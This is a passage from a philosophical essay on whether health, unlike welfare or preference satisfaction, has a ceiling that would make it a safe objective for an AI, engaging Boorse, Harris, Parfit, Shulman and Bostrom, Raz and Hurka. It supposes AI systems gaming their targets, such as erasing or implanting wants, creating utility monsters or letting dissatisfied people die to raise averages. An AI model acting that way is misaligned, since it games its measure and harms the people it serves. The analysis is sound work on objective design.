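Boorse illustrates this with a diagram in which several lines, one for each bodily function, cross at a single point, the species norm. Below that point the lines represent disease, and above it they represent positive health. Medicine tries to move people upwards, which brings the lines closer together below the norm but spreads them further and further apart above it.

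Suppose normal strength and normal speed are both 100 on an invented scale. One patient has a strength of 60 and normal speed, and another has a speed of 60 and normal strength. Curing them brings both patients to 100 on both measures. Doctors who disagree about whether strength matters more than speed can still agree on what a cure would be. Now suppose the doctors continue past the cure and can raise either strength or speed to 140 in each patient, but not both. The two results are equally far from the norm, so the norm gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

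The difference arises because doctors want to improve people's condition, not because illness is easier to measure than excellence. Many illnesses are equally severe, just as many kinds of excellence are equally great, and Boorse observes that doctors who wanted to make people ill would also have to choose among illnesses.

The convergence is less complete than in the diagram. A hospital that can afford to treat only one of the two patients has to decide, without help from the norm, whether strength or speed matters more. This question of priority disappears once there is enough money to treat both, whereas above the norm more money only lets people move further apart.

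Boorse ranks the missing limit as the "least important" of the three differences. This is a problem for the argument from the ceiling, which relies only on the limit. Suppose designers capped the sum of strength and speed at 240. An AI could then complete its task by turning everyone into weightlifters or everyone into sprinters, and the cap would not determine which. Many people would find either result alarming. Other improvements may have no obvious limit, yet hardly anyone would mind them. Boorse suggests keeping the name "positive health" for gains in function that do not reduce other functions, and thinks exercise may provide such gains for most people. Harris's button for making everyone a little more creative and compassionate is a similar case. If the worry is that an AI will impose one ideal of life on everybody, the lack of a single direction matters more than the lack of a limit.

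But Boorse had human doctors in mind, whose time and money run out long before the possible improvements do. An AI that could keep improving people indefinitely would also keep consuming land, energy and materials, even if everyone agreed on the direction. So his ranking probably understates how much the limit matters for a powerful optimizer, though it is still a good reason not to rest the whole argument on the limit.

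Harris considers a conflict of the same kind in his 2011 essay. If being able to jump high always meant being less flexible, orthopaedists who specialize in basketball would disagree with those who specialize in yoga. He thinks this would not harm medicine, because they would be arguing about very small deviations from a common standard of health. This reply works for health because both kinds of patient are close to the norm, where the lines in Boorse's diagram have barely begun to separate. Harris's moral landscape has peaks but no norm in the middle, and he accepts that two people might want to move society towards different peaks, just as one climber might choose Everest and another K2.

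He doubts that people's peaks are very far apart. He thinks people would reach similar judgments about what is best if they could try every possible experience and remember them all perfectly. Nobody can run this test, so this remains a conjecture. If it is true, welfare has a direction after all, and the argument against his comparison has to rely mainly on welfare having no limit.

Even then, an AI would need a way to compare different kinds of gain. The philosopher Russell Blackford, who wrote what Harris thought was the most searching review of the book, argues in *measurement or metric problem* (2011) that nobody can consistently hold both that well-being lacks a metric and that morality is ultimately about maximizing it. He isn't sure how far Harris is committed to both claims. People can often manage without a metric because they need to know only roughly which lives are better. A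 machine that ranks outcomes by their scores needs something more exact, so its designers would have to decide, for example, how much security a gain in creativity is worth.

### One better life, or more lives

Harris (2024), in *Facts & Values*, writes of "horizons to well-being past which we cannot see". He defines the peaks of his landscape as the heights of flourishing possible for any conscious system, human or not. Total welfare can rise because individual lives go better or because there are more of them, and a limit on one does not limit the other.

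The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gains enormously by devouring people. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster to increase total utility. Harris accepts the monster's claim, but according to van der Merwe, he considers such other-worldly cases largely irrelevant to actual moral concerns and thinks Nozick overlooked the bad psychological effects that the arrangement would have on society. Neither qualification would help much if somebody gave an AI the goal of maximizing welfare. The AI might be able to build the creature, and it would just subtract the bad effects on everyone else from the creature's gains.

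In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) doubts that anyone can imagine such a creature. If billions of people lived on starvation rations so that it could have everything else, even a small part of its wealth would relieve a great deal of misery. So for the arrangement to produce the most happiness, the creature's life would have to be millions of times as good as the best life anyone knows, a gap like the one between a fortunate human being and an oyster. Parfit calls the creature "a deep impossibility", meaning that its existence would require a major change in the laws of nature, including those of human nature. He also suggests that people faced with such a godlike being might begin to doubt their right to equality.

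A utility monster is easier to imagine as an enormous population than as a single being. Ten billion people whose lives are each worth 100 points have a trillion points between them. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 point each, have twice as many. If the best outcome is the one with the greatest total, the second population is better, a result Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. He compares the enormous population to a heap of milk bottles with a single drop in each, which can contain more milk than a few full ones, and calls it another utility monster. It requires no change in human nature and is only technically impossible, because resources are limited. According to Van der Merwe, Harris responds that the case shows only that some moral questions may be hard or impossible to answer in practice.

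The two monsters affect the second premise differently. If each life could contain at most 100 points of welfare, Nozick's monster could not exist, but total welfare could still grow with every birth. Limiting each person's welfare limits the total only if the number of people is also limited.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make both monsters real. They begin by noting that human biology limits how much anyone can benefit. People can live only so long, feel only so much joy and have only so many children, so for human beings as they are now, welfare may have a ceiling of a sort. Welfare becomes open-ended when somebody changes human beings or creates other beings who can benefit more. A target of normal functioning rules this out because it takes the species as given.

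Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Some of their reasons to expect such beings concern the quality of a single life. Pain and pleasure evolved to guide animals' behaviour, and an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or sexual encounter matters nearly as much. The worst pains may therefore have evolved to be more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers designing a mind would not have to copy this imbalance, and they could also leave out boredom. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Pleasure may have a maximum intensity, which a mind reaches when the feeling takes up all its attention, but Shulman and Bostrom think that a larger mind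 might then contain a greater amount of maximally intense pleasure.

Their other reasons are that digital minds could be numerous and could need little energy. People can copy software as fast as they can supply hardware for it. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would sustain 120 months of life instead of one.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper doesn't separate reasons about the quality of each life from reasons about the number of lives. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual who is better than any human at turning resources into well-being, but its first reason for expecting them is that digital minds could reproduce quickly and outnumber people. A large number of ordinary minds can outweigh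 humanity without including a single super-beneficiary. The objection is fair, and it matters because a ceiling on each life would address only the reasons about quality.

This assumes that digital minds could have welfare, and Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. If it could, they say, a simple utilitarian would have to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. They prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. In total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger. Most people might accept that compromise, but an AI that strictly maximized total welfare would not, because giving the last 0.01%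 to super-beneficiaries would still increase the total slightly.

### Could there be a health monster?

If health has a ceiling, a similar monster for health should be impossible. Suppose a person's health ranges from 0 at death to 1 at normal functioning. No patient can gain more than 1, so no patient can gain more from a healthy person's death than that person loses. A health service might still accept many small harms to save a patient's life, but her claim would end when she recovered. On the unlimited view of positive health, there is no maximum, so the Bionic Woman could become a monster by adding functions forever.

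A patient with an incurable disease is a more realistic worry. Suppose doctors can always improve her condition slightly, at enormous expense, but never cure her. An AI told to bring every patient to normal functioning might devote whole hospitals to her and never finish. Unlike Nozick's monster, she gains very little from what she receives, so an AI that maximized total health would neglect her.

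A health target can also lack a stopping point if it counts the total number of healthy people. Each person can add at most 1 to the score, but every healthy birth raises the total. An AI with this target would have a reason to fill the world with healthy people, whether or not anyone wanted them. Doctors have no such reason, because their task is to look after the patients they have. Medicine therefore has a stopping point partly because of this restriction, and not only because of how health is defined. A welfare target could be restricted in the same way, which would remove the incentive to create more people, but the AI could still have a reason to keep raising one person's welfare without limit.

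### Do preferences have a limit?

Preference targets raise a different problem, because people often assume that a utility function can rise without limit. Decision theorists use utility functions to represent preferences, usually by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method. Suppose that Ann prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and is indifferent between a certain cup of tea and a gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of water. Her utilities could be 0 for water, 0.6 for tea and 1 for coffee. They could equally well be 5, 605 and 1,005, because 60% of 1,005 plus 40% of 5 is 605. The larger numbers do not mean that Ann wants coffee more. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on this method, the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences.

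Ann's utilities don't have to be unbounded either. If there are finitely many outcomes, one has the highest utility, and if there are infinitely many, their utilities may approach a limit without reaching it. There is even an argument that her utilities should have a limit. Suppose they had none, so that some outcome was worth at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. Then a gamble could give Ann a half chance of the first, a quarter chance of the second, an eighth chance of the third, and so on. Each possibility adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If Ann went by expected utility, she would have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing this gamble, with water otherwise, to any certain outcome. Many people would rather conclude that her utilities have a limit.

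Even with such a limit, some preference targets can be insatiable, to use the philosopher Joseph Raz's term, though others can be fully satisfied. For example, Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody presses a particular red button at least once.

Human wants are harder to satisfy completely, partly because they change. People enjoy a repeated pleasure less as they grow bored or build up tolerance, so someone who gets what she wants often soon wants something else. Harris points out that people also don't know what they would prefer with more experience and information. An AI that tried to satisfy people's current wants would keep facing new ones. If its designers limited it to the wants people had on a particular day, it would go on satisfying wants that people no longer had.

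The AI might also change what people want. Suppose that Ann has ten wants and has satisfied eight. If the AI's score is the proportion of wants satisfied, it can raise the score from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 by making her forget the other two. If the score is the number satisfied, it can give her a thousand new wants, each for a particular red button to be pressed, and then press the buttons. It can keep raising this score by adding more wants, because the number has no maximum.

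Harris would welcome some changes of this kind. He imagines a utopia in which scientists painlessly give everyone a "firmware update", so that psychopaths no longer want to torture their neighbours and a dictator can enjoy his cognac without millions starving outside his palace. Harris can defend the update because he judges preferences by well-being. An AI whose only standard was preference satisfaction could not distinguish this update from one that made everybody want red buttons.

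Some wants also conflict with other people's. If two sisters each want to be the richer one, at most one can get her wish, however rich they both become. Shulman and Bostrom describe pleasure from relative status or power as "structurally scarce". This rivalry keeps the total amount of satisfaction below its maximum rather than making it unlimited, but each sister always has a use for more money. If each sister had her own AI working for her, neither AI would ever be finished. A single AI working for both could not solve the problem with money, and might do better by changing what the sisters wanted.

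Adding up satisfaction across people makes the target even more open-ended. Ann's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number, so nobody can add them to anyone else's without first choosing a common scale. One simple method lets everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, which prevents anyone from becoming a monster through the strength of their desires alone. Shulman and Bostrom object that methods which give everyone an equal say might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Such methods also leave out the emotions people normally use to judge how strongly someone wants something.

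The method doesn't limit the total either, because each new mind can add another point. A digital mind that wants only a button pressed needs almost no resources to add its full point, while a person with expensive tastes may never get past 0.5. Some philosophers would exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would make much difference, because designers could give digital minds respectable wants, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

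Dividing the total by the number of people brings back a maximum of 1, but it also gives the AI a reason to get rid of anyone who is dissatisfied. Parfit noticed that if the best outcome is the one in which people's lives go best on average, and the average includes only people who are alive after the act, then it would be better to kill everyone except the most ecstatic. A health target has the same fault if it measures the proportion of living people who function normally, because a hospital could raise that proportion by letting its patients die.

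## The case that health has no fixed ceiling either

The contrast between health and welfare has so far depended on Boorse's definition, under which a person whose parts all work normally cannot become healthier. Many writers on medicine think of health differently, and much of what doctors do is hard to describe in Boorse's terms. If people can always become healthier, an AI told to promote health would have no more of a stopping point than one told to promote welfare. The argument from the ceiling would then not defeat Sam Harris's comparison, but health would also be no safer a target than welfare in this respect.

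### Aristotle on the doctor's aim

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle criticizes traders who accumulate money without limit because they treat it as an end in itself. A household needs only so much property, because property is a means to living well. Aristotle compares money-making with medicine to explain how a pursuit can lack a limit. In the translation given by Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, medicine pursues health "in an unlimited way", as every art pursues its own end. The end limits only the means used to pursue it, so a doctor gives only as much of a drug as the patient's health requires.

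Baker takes this to mean that nothing within medicine tells a doctor to settle for less health. The main limits come from practical and political wisdom, which aim at happiness. If a public doctor urged everyone to avoid soldiering and philosophy because both can damage health, a wise politician would have grounds to overrule him. A doctor who respects a patient's refusal of treatment is using good judgment, not medical expertise. Aristotle suggests that health may not be good for someone who would eat anything to get it, and Baker thinks he may have had human flesh in mind. On this view, medicine is safe because practical and political wisdom govern it, and an AI whose only objective was health would be like medicine without that control.

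But someone can pursue a thing without limit even though the thing itself has one. Baker discusses Aristotle's example of slimming, which has to stop once the body is slim because going further would emaciate the patient. Aristotle treats health similarly in the *Eudemian Ethics*, which Lee translates in *Virtue and Contemplation in Eudemian Ethics 8.3*. He says that doctors look to a standard to judge whether a body is healthy and how far to produce each thing, and that if they do less or more than the standard requires, the body will be "healthy no longer". A doctor can therefore overshoot health, just as a doctor can overshoot the healthy range for blood sugar.

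The two remarks are compatible. Aristotle's doctor wants the patient to be as healthy as possible, which means being in the right condition. Baker notes that in another work Aristotle assumes that anyone who aims at health aims at the greatest degree of it, other things being equal, but a greatest degree is still a ceiling. Aristotle therefore gives good support to the claim that medicine itself sets no limit on its pursuit of health, but little support to the claim that health has no maximum.

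Aristotle also compares medicine with ethics, more than two thousand years before Harris. He says a virtuous person needs a standard for how much money and good fortune to pursue, just as a doctor needs one for treatment. His standard is whatever will *most* promote the contemplation of god, which implies a right amount of money but no obvious limit on contemplation. Lee argues that a virtuous person should promote contemplation only through virtuous activity, which sets boundaries on the pursuit. Even so, Aristotle's comparison pairs health, a target doctors can overshoot, with contemplation, of which more is apparently better.

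### A standard that rises with medicine

In the introduction to *The Moral Landscape*, Harris writes that a person today can consider himself healthy if he has no detectable disease, can exercise, and can expect to live into his eighties without obvious decrepitude. But he says this standard may change. If the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey is right that ageing is an engineering problem, being able to walk a mile on your hundredth birthday "will not always constitute 'health'". People might one day consider it a profound disability to be unable to run a marathon at the age of five hundred. Harris denies that this would make today's standard arbitrary. He expects science to keep revising the meaning of both health and well-being, and counts this as a similarity between them.

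Suppose "healthy" means being in as good a condition as the best available medicine can produce. This standard rises as medicine improves, which is no problem for an ordinary doctor, because her daily work doesn't change it. An AI that invented new treatments would keep raising it. If the AI invented a treatment that doubled people's stamina, everyone who hadn't had it would no longer count as healthy. The AI could finish treating them all, but its next invention would raise the standard again, so its work would never end.

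On Boorse's theory, the standard rises for a different reason. Hofmann (2017) points out in *Limits to human enhancement* that interventions that alter the normal functioning of a species also alter what counts as disease. If an AI gave nearly everyone an athlete's heart, an ordinary heart might count as diseased. But the standard would rise only after the AI had made the change, so it would have given the AI no reason to start. Designers could also keep the standard from rising by fixing it at what was typical in a particular year. Harris's example suggests, however, that people in later centuries might find that standard as miserably low as most people now would find the health of a medieval village.

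### "Complete" well-being

The World Health Organization's constitution, in force since 1948, defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", so someone with no disease at all may still fall short of it. Lalumera (2025), in *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy*, collects the objections critics have raised since then. They argue that nobody can reach such a state, so the definition may apply to no one, and that it is vague and hard to turn into a measurement. They also argue that it fits old and chronically ill people badly and, by tying health to happiness, turns the whole of life into a medical matter. Hamilton (2010), in *The concept of health*, asks how anyone could tell that they had achieved complete well-being.

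Lalumera also credits the definition's broad wording with leaving the organization free, after the Second World War, to work on poverty and education, which had until then been outside medicine. But a definition that serves well as a public body's charter can still be a bad objective for a machine. Nobody expected the organization to finish its work, and its budget and member governments have always restrained it.

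The word "complete" gives this definition a ceiling of sorts, because nobody can be more than completely well. But it is much harder to say what someone's social well-being still lacks than to list the diseases a patient still has, so an AI with this objective could not check whether it had finished.

The definition also makes the comparison between health and welfare trivial, because under it health is complete well-being, and the comparison is between well-being and itself. The comparison then loses its force, since doctors' long success in treating measles and broken legs is no evidence that anyone can safely pursue complete well-being.

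A wider idea of health doesn't have to be more demanding. In 2011 Machteld Huber and other Dutch health professionals proposed that people are healthy if they can adapt to the difficulties they meet, whether bodily, emotional or social, and look after themselves. Lalumera explains that on this account very old people, and people with several illnesses, can be healthy if they function in everyday life. This standard is easier to meet than Boorse's, but it is less clear that it sets a ceiling, since a person who copes with one misfortune might always become able to cope with a worse one.

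### Vaccination and the line between treatment and enhancement

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues more directly against a ceiling. According to Hofmann, he holds that treatment is one kind of enhancement. On this "welfarist" view, the purpose of medicine is to make people's lives go better, and curing disease is one way to do that. The philosopher John Harris argues that the distinction between treatment and enhancement would not matter morally even if someone could draw it clearly, because an enhancement is worth pursuing on its own merits.

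Vaccination is the example critics use most, because it looks like both prevention and an enhancement of the immune system. A vaccinated child can fight off a virus that would make most unvaccinated children ill, but nobody calls the unvaccinated children diseased. If treatment means restoring what a patient has lost, the vaccine is not treatment, yet hardly anyone thinks doctors overstep their role by giving it.

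For Boorse, a doctor who vaccinates is only acting early, and his defenders could add that a measles vaccine makes the immune system do something it typically does after an infection anyway, without the illness. That reply works less well for an imaginary injection that protects people from a virus no human immune system can defeat, because the injection would add a new ability to prevent a disease. If its purpose makes it acceptable, then so are stronger bones, which prevent fractures, and a cat's night vision, if it prevents falls in the dark. A person's present health may have a ceiling, but there is no obvious limit to how well a doctor could protect it. Vaccination is therefore a more serious problem for the argument from the ceiling than the old dispute over labels suggests.

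Ordinary medicine already does more than repair malfunctioning organs. Hofmann lists obstetrics, palliative care and cosmetic dentistry among its accepted activities. Surgeons alter well-functioning organs to treat type 2 diabetes, and some forms of assisted reproduction once regarded as enhancement now count as treatment.

Hofmann reports three arguments from Erik Malmquist for keeping the line between avoiding disease and enhancement: disease prevents people from flourishing in a more basic way than the lack of an enhancement does, avoiding disease is usually more urgent as a matter of justice, and it is an easier goal to specify. The third is the most useful to anyone designing an AI. People can say fairly exactly what it would take to remove the causes of cystic fibrosis, but not what it would take to make someone more intelligent. Malmquist admits that these arguments do not establish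 a firm boundary.

John Harris tried to replace the concept of disease with that of a "harmed condition", which is supposed to need no notion of what is normal. *Harris, harmed states, and sexed bodies* replies that it does need one. Because male and female bodies differ, deciding whether someone is in a harmed condition sometimes requires knowing what people of that sex can normally do. For instance, a woman who cannot become pregnant may well seem harmed, while few people would say the same of a man. Harris could insist that the man is harmed too, but then lacking an ability could count as a harm to someone whenever having it would do them good, and the list of harms would never end.

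In *Regarding the End of Medicine*, the physician Leon Kass worries that if doctors lose sight of medicine's purpose, medicine could become merely a set of powerful means, and the doctor "a scalpel for hire". That criticism is not quite fair to Savulescu, because his doctors would have a purpose, their patients' welfare. It applies better to doctors who do whatever their patients ask.

Hofmann finds no decisive argument on either side. He thinks disease provides a better limit than nature or therapy, but he would rather look for one in the idea of enhancement. He argues that supporters of enhancement keep confusing "better" with "more". Being prevented from thinking is bad for people, but it doesn't follow that thinking more would make them better off. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should therefore specify what it would improve and provide evidence that it will.

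Few proposals for human enhancement would pass this test now, but a very capable AI might repeatedly produce ones that do. Hofmann says enhancements that pass are good and should go ahead. Although his rule can exclude bad enhancements, it sets no limit on the number of good ones.

### How health services count

Health services have to make decisions even while philosophers disagree. One of Lalumera's examples is whether to spend money promoting a papillomavirus vaccine or a shingles vaccine. Economists usually compare such options in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year of illness counts as less, and death counts as 0. Some scales go below 0 for conditions that people consider worse than death. No year can count for more than 1, so a year of the Bionic Woman's life would count for no more than anyone else's healthy year, but there is no cap on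 the number of years.

Suppose a woman of seventy has severe arthritis and can expect ten more years at a quality of 0.7, which makes 7 QALYs. A drug that cured her arthritis would bring the total to 10. A drug that doubled her remaining years but left the arthritis alone would bring it to 20 × 0.7 = 14. An AI that maximized QALYs would choose the second drug and then look for one that gave her forty years. Better quality can add at most 0.3 to each of her years, while the gain from extra years has no limit.

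Hofmann mentions Tithonus, who in Greek myth received eternal life, as a warning that more is not always better. In the usual version, he went on ageing. If each year of frail old age counts as only 0.1 QALYs, then after 800 such years he has as many QALYs as someone who lived 80 years in perfect health, and his total keeps growing.

Discounting prevents this. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, normally discounts future benefits at 3.5% a year. This means dividing the value of a year by 1.035 for every year of delay, so a healthy year that begins ten years from now counts as about 0.71. An endless life in full health is then worth

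1 + 1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + … ≈ 29.6,

and Tithonus's endless old age is worth a tenth of that, or slightly less than 3. The total for each person now has a finite maximum, though it is still not satiable. The first hundred healthy years are worth about 28.6, and all the years after that, however many there are, add less than 1 between them. An AI using this score would not risk much for anybody's five-hundredth birthday, but it would still arrange one if it could do so cheaply.

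### Moving the line

Doctors also change the threshold for diagnosing a condition. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. (The first figure is the pressure when the heart beats and the second is the pressure between beats.) By the guideline's estimates, the new definition alone raised the proportion of American adults with the condition from 32% to 46%. Many of the newly diagnosed had previously been classed as having "prehypertension". Hofmann quotes a description of people in such "pre-disease" categories as "patients in waiting". The guideline recommended drugs for only slightly more people than before, and recommended changes in diet and exercise for most of the newly diagnosed.

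The new definition covers roughly three quarters of Americans over 65. Blood pressure that high is therefore typical for their age, and it is hard to see how Boorse could call it a disease unless he blamed it on their environment. The guideline's definition is based on risk. Heart attacks and strokes become more common as blood pressure rises, with no jump at any particular reading, so doctors have to decide where treatment becomes worthwhile. The line they choose matters less than the differences on either side of it, much as on Hausman's scale of efficiency.

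Yet experts couldn't keep lowering the threshold forever, because people whose blood pressure is too low feel dizzy and faint, and at the extreme their organs fail. Blood pressure remains a homeostatic target even if doctors disagree about the upper end of the range. The 2017 change shows that experts can move the ceiling, and that millions more people can immediately qualify for a diagnosis when they do, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

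### Ageing

Ageing is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that health is complete at normal functioning. A 1928 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which Hofmann quotes, dismissed the idea that anyone could defer old age and called senescence a normal process, "intrinsic, inheritable, fixed in the germ plasm". Boorse's theory leads to a similar conclusion, because someone who declines at the usual rate remains typical of his age group.

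Suppose, using invented figures, that men's kidneys score 100 on average at thirty and 60 at eighty, and that a score 20 or more points below the average for a man's age counts as disease. A score of 60 is then diseased at thirty but healthy at eighty, because the norm falls with age. An AI that aimed only to bring each man up to the norm for his age would treat the younger man and leave the older one alone, although a score of 60 might trouble both of them equally. Researchers such as de Grey consider the older man's decline a target too.

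Like Kingma, Hamilton questions Boorse's choice of reference classes. He asks why they are not narrower, limited for instance to people who live in the same place and do similar work. One could also ask why they are not wider. Babies need their own standard, but that is no reason to give old people one. A theory could compare children with children and every adult with a typical twenty-five-year-old. Ordinary ageing would then be a disease.

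Even this theory would have a ceiling, at the functioning of a typical person of twenty-five. Harris's marathon runner would not exceed it. Many people of twenty-five could run a marathon if they trained, so a person who could still run one at five hundred would only have kept an ability that young people already have. Harris also describes de Grey as believing that ageing admits of "a full solution", which suggests that the task could be completed.

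The number of years someone can be healthy has no such limit. Someone who has been healthy for five centuries is no healthier today than someone who has been healthy for five decades, so an AI that looked only at people's present condition would gain nothing from the extra time. But few designers would want an AI that is indifferent to whether its patients will be alive next year. Once the objective includes future health, a death at any age lowers the score, so the AI has a reason to postpone every death.

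### One word or two concepts?

Lalumera reports that medical reviews usually describe four families of health concepts: the absence of disease (which includes Boorse's concept), well-being, the capacity to function, and adaptation or resilience. She thinks philosophers should ask which purpose matters most and whether the people who promote it are entitled to decide, rather than look for the one true concept. Epidemiologists find the absence of disease useful because it is easy to measure, whereas researchers testing a cancer drug may also want to know whether it improved patients' lives. On her approach, whether health has a ceiling depends on what the concept is needed for.

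Most of the evidence fits the view that the word "health" covers more than one concept. The World Health Organization and Savulescu are concerned with well-being, and their arguments would be no stronger or weaker if everyone called it that. A health service that counts QALYs values longer life as well as better health. Normal functioning still has a ceiling. But the argument from that ceiling also assumes that medicine shows such a target to be safe, and doctors have never pursued normal functioning alone. An AI told to do what medicine does would also inherit its open-ended aims.

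Hamilton would resist dividing the concept in two. He follows Aristotle in thinking that people judge a person's health and a person's life the way they judge whether a cat or a liver is doing well, by the typical standards of that kind of thing. (On Baker's reading, Aristotle kept health and happiness further apart, considering health a virtue of the body and only a precondition for happiness.) If Hamilton is right, there is a single concept, but that would not make health open-ended. The standards of a human form of life might instead put a ceiling on welfare.

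## Whether welfare can be given a ceiling, and what that costs

If people judge a human life as they judge a liver, by the standards of its kind, there should be some point at which a life is going well enough. Several philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by other routes. They hold that only some theories require ever more welfare, chiefly the kind of utilitarianism on which people should maximize pleasure. If they are right, designers could give an AI a welfare target with a stopping point.

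### Making people happy and maximizing pleasure

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguishes satiable principles, which we can meet completely, from insatiable ones, which we can always meet to a higher degree. Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* that Raz thinks the principle of making people happy is satiable and the principle of maximizing pleasure is not. Raz criticizes utilitarians for reading the first as the second. A father who wants his daughter to be happy may find one day that she is, but if he wants her to have as much pleasure as possible, he will never be done, because she could always have another ice cream.

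Raz goes much further and claims that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. Edward doubts that this is consistent with what Raz later wrote about saving lives. A lifeguard sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other, and cannot reach both groups. The usual argument is that he has no reason to attempt the impossible and should save the three because three lives are worth more than two. Raz argues instead that the lifeguard has reason to save all five and, since he can't, should come as close as possible by saving three. Edward replies that Raz has accepted a demand that nobody can fully meet. Edward thinks the obvious reason to consider moral principles satiable is that people ought to do only what they can do, and Raz no longer seems able to rely on that reason.

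This objection proves less than Edward thinks. The lifeguard can't save all five swimmers, but the task would still be complete once all five were ashore. A principle can have a point of completion even when circumstances keep someone from reaching it. Edward's example does offer designers a practical warning, though. A lifeguard with a satiable goal will never finish if new swimmers keep getting into trouble.

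Raz also suggests that a happy person cannot become happier, just as a perfectly round circle cannot become rounder. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, thinks this is a mistake. The extra ice cream may not make the daughter happier, but a more intense satisfaction with her life as a whole would. Hurka instead limits the moral demand, holding that once she is simply happy, nobody has a duty to make her happier.

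Hurka's version limits what people owe one another but not welfare itself, whereas on Boorse's theory a healthy person has no more health to gain. A designer could still impose a ceiling by giving an AI no credit for happiness above a certain level. But the AI would then pass up ways to make people's lives better, and someone would have to justify that.

### Turning down the better option

Satisficing might be the explanation. Slote (1985) argues in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that it can be rational even for someone thinking only of his own good. His first example is a man who has to sell his house because he is moving. The man sets a satisfactory price and doesn't try for more, although he isn't afraid of failing to sell and could use the money. Still, he would not take the lower of two equally firm offers. Herbert Simon similarly wrote that when a firm knows of several options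 that are good enough, it chooses the best of them.

Slote wants to show that a rational person may go further and refuse something better that is readily available. Suppose you have had a good lunch and there is a refrigerator of free snacks beside your desk. You would enjoy one, and you are neither dieting nor too busy, but you don't take one because you are fine as you are. Someone might object that you lose nothing by skipping a snack you don't want, so Slote turns to fairy tales, where more is at stake. A hero with a single wish asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life, though he may well admit that he would be better off with more. Fairy tales often moralize about human folly, but they don't generally portray this hero as foolish.

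These examples are persuasive partly because the person who goes without is the one who decides, whereas an AI with a welfare target decides for other people. If a colleague would like a snack and you hold the refrigerator shut because she already looks content, you are not being moderate. Hurka says a bystander has no duty to fetch her a snack, which seems right, but stopping her from getting one herself is different.

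Hurka also distinguishes two rules that people tend to conflate as satisficing. The absolute-level rule counts a result as good enough if it reaches a fixed threshold, while the comparative rule counts it as good enough if it comes reasonably close to the best the agent could do. Suppose the threshold is 70, a man in severe pain is at 20, and the best available drug would bring him to 60. The absolute-level rule requires the drug because every improvement below the threshold counts. A comparative rule that required three quarters of the possible improvement would allow the agent to leave him at 50, even if the full dose cost nothing. Hurka finds this unacceptable and accepts only the absolute-level rule.

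Hurka accepts it only for some kinds of good. He thinks it suits what he calls subjective values, such as pleasure, happiness and the satisfaction of desires, but not perfectionist values, such as knowledge and achievement, which are supposed to be good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Someone with the talent of Bach or Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with very little effort. If the duty to develop one's talents ended there, the most gifted people would have the least to do, which he thinks is backwards. He finds the same contrast in everyday language. A popular song tells people to be happy, not to be as happy as they can be, while the Olympic motto urges athletes to be faster, not just reasonably fast.

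Phrases like these are fairly weak evidence. "The greatest happiness of the greatest number" is as familiar as the song, as Hurka acknowledges, and he claims only that the balance of intuition favours his pairing. If he is right, designers can reasonably cap pleasure and preference satisfaction, but excellence has no natural stopping point. This is surprising, because one might expect pleasure to be the more dangerous target for an AI. Many people value both pleasure and excellence, and an AI that served them could stop making them more comfortable but continue trying to make them more learned without limit.

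### Having enough

In a related argument about how to distribute goods, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt held in 1987 that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* (Chung, 2016), Frankfurt's "enough" means a standard of reasonable contentment, which may differ from person to person.

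Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, supports the idea with a case set in Beverly Hills. Ten rich people have lives at level 80, and ten thousand super-rich people have lives at level 90. Somebody can give fine wine to either group, which would raise each recipient by two points. A theory that always favours the worse off gives extra weight to benefiting the ten, and might even imply that they should get the wine instead of the ten thousand. Crisp thinks this is absurd, since nobody at level 80 has a special claim on anyone's help. He concludes that priority for the worse off comes from compassion, and that compassion no longer applies once a person has enough for a sufficiently good life.

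Crisp still leaves room for concern above the threshold. A well-off person with a bad headache no longer calls for compassion in his technical sense, but ordinary benevolence is still a reason to give her a painkiller. He finds it plausible that above the threshold people should produce as much welfare as they can. An AI built on this principle would help the badly off first, then maximize welfare once everybody had enough. Liam Shields similarly argues that our reasons change in kind when people have secured enough, which is a weaker claim than that the reasons end. Even Frankfurt's doctrine, if it concerns only distribution, allows someone to pursue greater total welfare afterwards. These views give an AI a first priority, but most of them don't set a point at which it should stop increasing welfare.

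### Set points

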